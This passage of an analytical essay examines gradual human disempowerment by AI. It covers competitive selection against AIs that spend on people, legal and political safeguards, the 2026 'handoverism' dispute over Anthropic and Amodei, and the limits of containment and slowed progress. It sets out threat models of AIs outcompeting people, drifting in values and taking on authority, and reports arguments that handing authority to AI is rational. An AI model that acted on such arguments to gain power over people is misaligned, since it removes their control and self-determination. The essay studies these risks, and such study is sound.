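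### Why competition may favour AIs that neglect people

The owners in these examples choose to hand over control, but even if nobody did, competition could change which AIs exist. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection can act on any population, biological or not, whose members differ, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates partly because of those traits. AIs could easily meet these conditions, since developers copy successful models and abandon the rest. AIs that spend less on people would then tend to spread faster, as Millidge also feared.

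Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources, and both could grow by 10 percent a year. The first puts everything into growth. The second grows by 8 percent because it spends the other 2 percent on people. The table shows what happens to the second group.

| Years | Its share of all AI resources | Its yearly spending on people, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 25 | 39% | 7 times as much |
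| 50 | 29% | 47 times as much |
| 100 | 14% | 2,200 times as much |

The second group's share falls from 50 percent to about 29 percent over 50 years, but it ends up spending far more on people than it did at the start. If people can buy what they need at steady prices, the result is relative disempowerment, in which people become much richer while the AIs that care about them become less important.

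The supply of land is nearly fixed. If its price rises as fast as the total wealth of the AIs, land will cost about 82 times as much after 50 years. People whose budget had grown to 47 times its original size by then could buy only 57 percent as much land as before, and after 100 years only 28 percent. For anything in fixed supply, people's shrinking share of wealth matters more than their growing income.

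How quickly the second group's share shrinks depends on how much growth it gives up by spending on people. If it spent only 0.5 percent on them and grew by 9.5 percent, it would still have about 44 percent after 50 years. Its share would shrink sooner if both groups grew faster. If the first group doubled every year and the second grew by 80 percent, the second would fall to 29 percent in under nine years.

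The example assumes that AIs gain nothing by caring for people. While people still own companies and choose which AIs to buy, an AI that treats them well may get more customers and grow faster. Selection would then favour kindness. This protection weakens as people's money and influence shrink, so it may fail when people most need it. Values can also drift without selection. AIs that keep learning from each other may gradually change what they want, and most random changes to values that suit people would make those values suit people less.

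A balance of power doesn't prevent any of this and could make it worse, because evenly matched rivals have the strongest reason to save every resource they can. A singleton wouldn't face that pressure, so if people controlled it, it could keep looking after them. This is the best argument for Bostrom's hope that one authority could end harmful competition.

### Could law, personal AIs or votes protect people?

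People's property rights might hold even if AIs owned most of the wealth. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should care less about whether robots share their values than about whether humans and robots live under the same laws. AIs that trade with each other also need courts and contracts. If they took everything from humans, each AI might fear being next. Retired people already live on savings that younger people could take by force, and they mostly don't have to worry about it.

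This assumes that the AIs can't find a way to deny people legal protection while keeping it for themselves. History gives some reason to doubt that. The United States made treaties with Native American nations when it wanted their help or feared their strength, and later broke many of them, while settlers kept their own property rights. Property rights also do little for people who own nothing and live on wages. Even an investor who earns the same return as the AIs, but has to spend part of it on food and rent, will own a shrinking share of the economy, like the second group in the table.

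In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that the law treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, states and businesses, without calling the AIs persons. Each of the four would check the others, much as courts and parliaments do. They acknowledge that the plan relies on liberal-democratic institutions that can distribute power. It would therefore have to start while those institutions still worked.

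Alternatively, everyone could have their own AI. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh rejects letting one or two AIs run things and imagines billions of AIs working for eight billion people. A personal AI could negotiate a lease, manage savings and explain a proposed law. It could also help its owner find a million others who want the same change.

Such AIs would have to be loyal, and strong enough to deal with the AIs of large companies, which may have far more chips. They would also face the same competition as Ball's managers. An owner who checks every contract will lose deals to one who lets the AI sign immediately. Over time, owners may rely on their AIs to tell them what is happening in the world and what to want from it. Loyal AIs would help with many problems, but their owners could end up approving decisions they no longer understood.

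People could also vote for limits while they still have power. They might tax AI profits and share the money, reserve some jobs for humans, or ban superintelligence. Handing control to AI is very unpopular with Americans, and some politicians already want limits. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

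This reply seems the most promising, but it depends heavily on timing. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read 2025 essay, predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that more of people's work will consist of controlling it. If so, voters would have plenty of time to correct mistakes. If the change takes only a few years, they may not notice how much bargaining power they have lost until they try to use it. A country that passed strict limits alone would also grow more slowly than its rivals, so lasting limits probably need an international agreement.

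### The dispute over handing power to AIs

Some people in the AI industry think that humanity will or should let AIs take charge. This view got the name "handoverism" in November 2026. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other future once superintelligence existed, and he preferred it to everybody dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier, guessed that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover.

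Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, then reported that such views were common inside Anthropic. Unnamed sources told her that some employees agreed that humanity should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. These employees reason that once an AI has been shown to prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even wrong. They usually give self-driving cars as an example.

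Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critical reply to Amodei, co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote the phrase in brackets as part of a question about what the company's vision was for a better world. The slide is therefore fairly weak evidence of a plan.

Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning government over to AI a terrible idea. People have defended autocracy since ancient times by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts the claim, but says societies shouldn't give up self-determination even if it is true. He says this applies "word for word" to rule by AI.

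He treated the automation of particular tasks as a separate matter. Letting an AI drive a car, design a drug or write a whole program can save lives and make people richer, and he thinks it is often good. But he would consider limits where AI builds the next AI with little supervision or takes jobs faster than people can adapt. He also wants caution when AI does alignment research, because people may be unable to trust its results. He expects people to keep some activities for themselves because they enjoy them. He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much.

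Some of his earlier remarks are hard to place on either side of this line. In a 2024 essay he suggested that AIs might one day distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He offered this as only one possible economy, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

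*Gradual Disempowerment* poses a deeper problem for Amodei's distinction, because people could lose power through the automation of tasks alone, without any parliament voting for government by AI. If AIs do most of the work, give officials most of their advice and write most of what voters read, elections can continue while deciding less and less. Amodei's concern about jobs touches on this, but he presents it as a disruption that people need time to adapt to, not as a loss of political leverage.

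*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build AI that replaces human labour at all, which Anthropic decided without asking anyone. It accepts that individuals might sensibly hand particular decisions to machines, but objects to a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone. In a September interview, Amodei had favoured some joint oversight by democratic governments and said it would take years, although he also thinks very powerful AI could arrive in 2027.

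In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports an AI handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi found Amodei's denial that he supports a handover consistent with his other public statements.

Executives at other companies also oppose a handover. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and that avoiding one probably requires the whole industry to change course. Neither statement explains how a company that keeps people in charge would compete with one that doesn't.

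Zvi thinks that none of the AI companies has a stable plan for keeping people in control. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes doing so with monitoring and with aligned AIs that stay ahead of misaligned ones, though he expects the current path to fail. Barak's approach would need a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Zvi says he doesn't know a good way to set one. The only other plan Zvi knows of that he considers better than handing control to AIs is not to build superintelligence.

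Dean Ball's remedies show how hard it is to keep humans in control of AI without concentrating power in a few people. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of his lecture, reports that he wanted developers to stop making the kinds of AI that endanger human control. It reports that he was also willing to consider restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. People as a whole might then keep control over AI, but most would have little influence over the trusted few.

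### Measuring lost influence

Nobody seems to have measured how much influence people have already lost to AI, though Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate it. One obvious measure is labour's share of national income, which they note has stayed close to 60 percent in the United States for over a century. A sharp fall would be a warning, but the share could also hold steady while people lost influence, since companies could keep paying managers who approved whatever their AIs proposed. Zvi says Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has called for reports to the government on how much of the relevant work companies have automated.

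It would also help to know whether people could stop using the AI systems they rely on. Staff at an office might overrule its AI in 5 percent of cases, but they can't reject the system itself if the office would have to close within a day of switching it off. Governments could test for this dependence by running some departments without AI for a week and recording what stopped working.

### Why containment and pacing don't remove this risk

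Containment works against an AI that escapes, copies itself or breaks into other computers, but the AIs in Critch's story do none of these things. They run where their owners put them and do the jobs their owners want done, so they set off no alarms. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has warned that AI companies are racing to prevent rogue takeovers while AI quietly outcompetes people throughout society, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*

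Slowing AI progress would delay the loss of the leverage people get from their work, but it wouldn't prevent it. Suppose labour's share of income would halve every ten years, falling from 60 percent to 15 percent in twenty. If AI progressed half as fast, the same fall might take forty. The extra twenty years would be valuable if voters used them to secure an income and some real authority that didn't depend on their work. Slower progress at the frontier also wouldn't stop companies from finding new uses for the models they already have.

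A permanent limit would be different, because people would keep much of their bargaining power if AI stayed too weak to replace most workers. Altman and Brockman propose something partly like this, a limit on how much smarter than people AI becomes, but they expect to raise it over time. Amodei would let AI become more capable as safety improves, and safety in this sense mostly means that an AI does what its developers intend and doesn't help people cause disasters. A perfectly obedient AI could pass every test of that kind of safety, and companies could then use it to replace nearly everyone.
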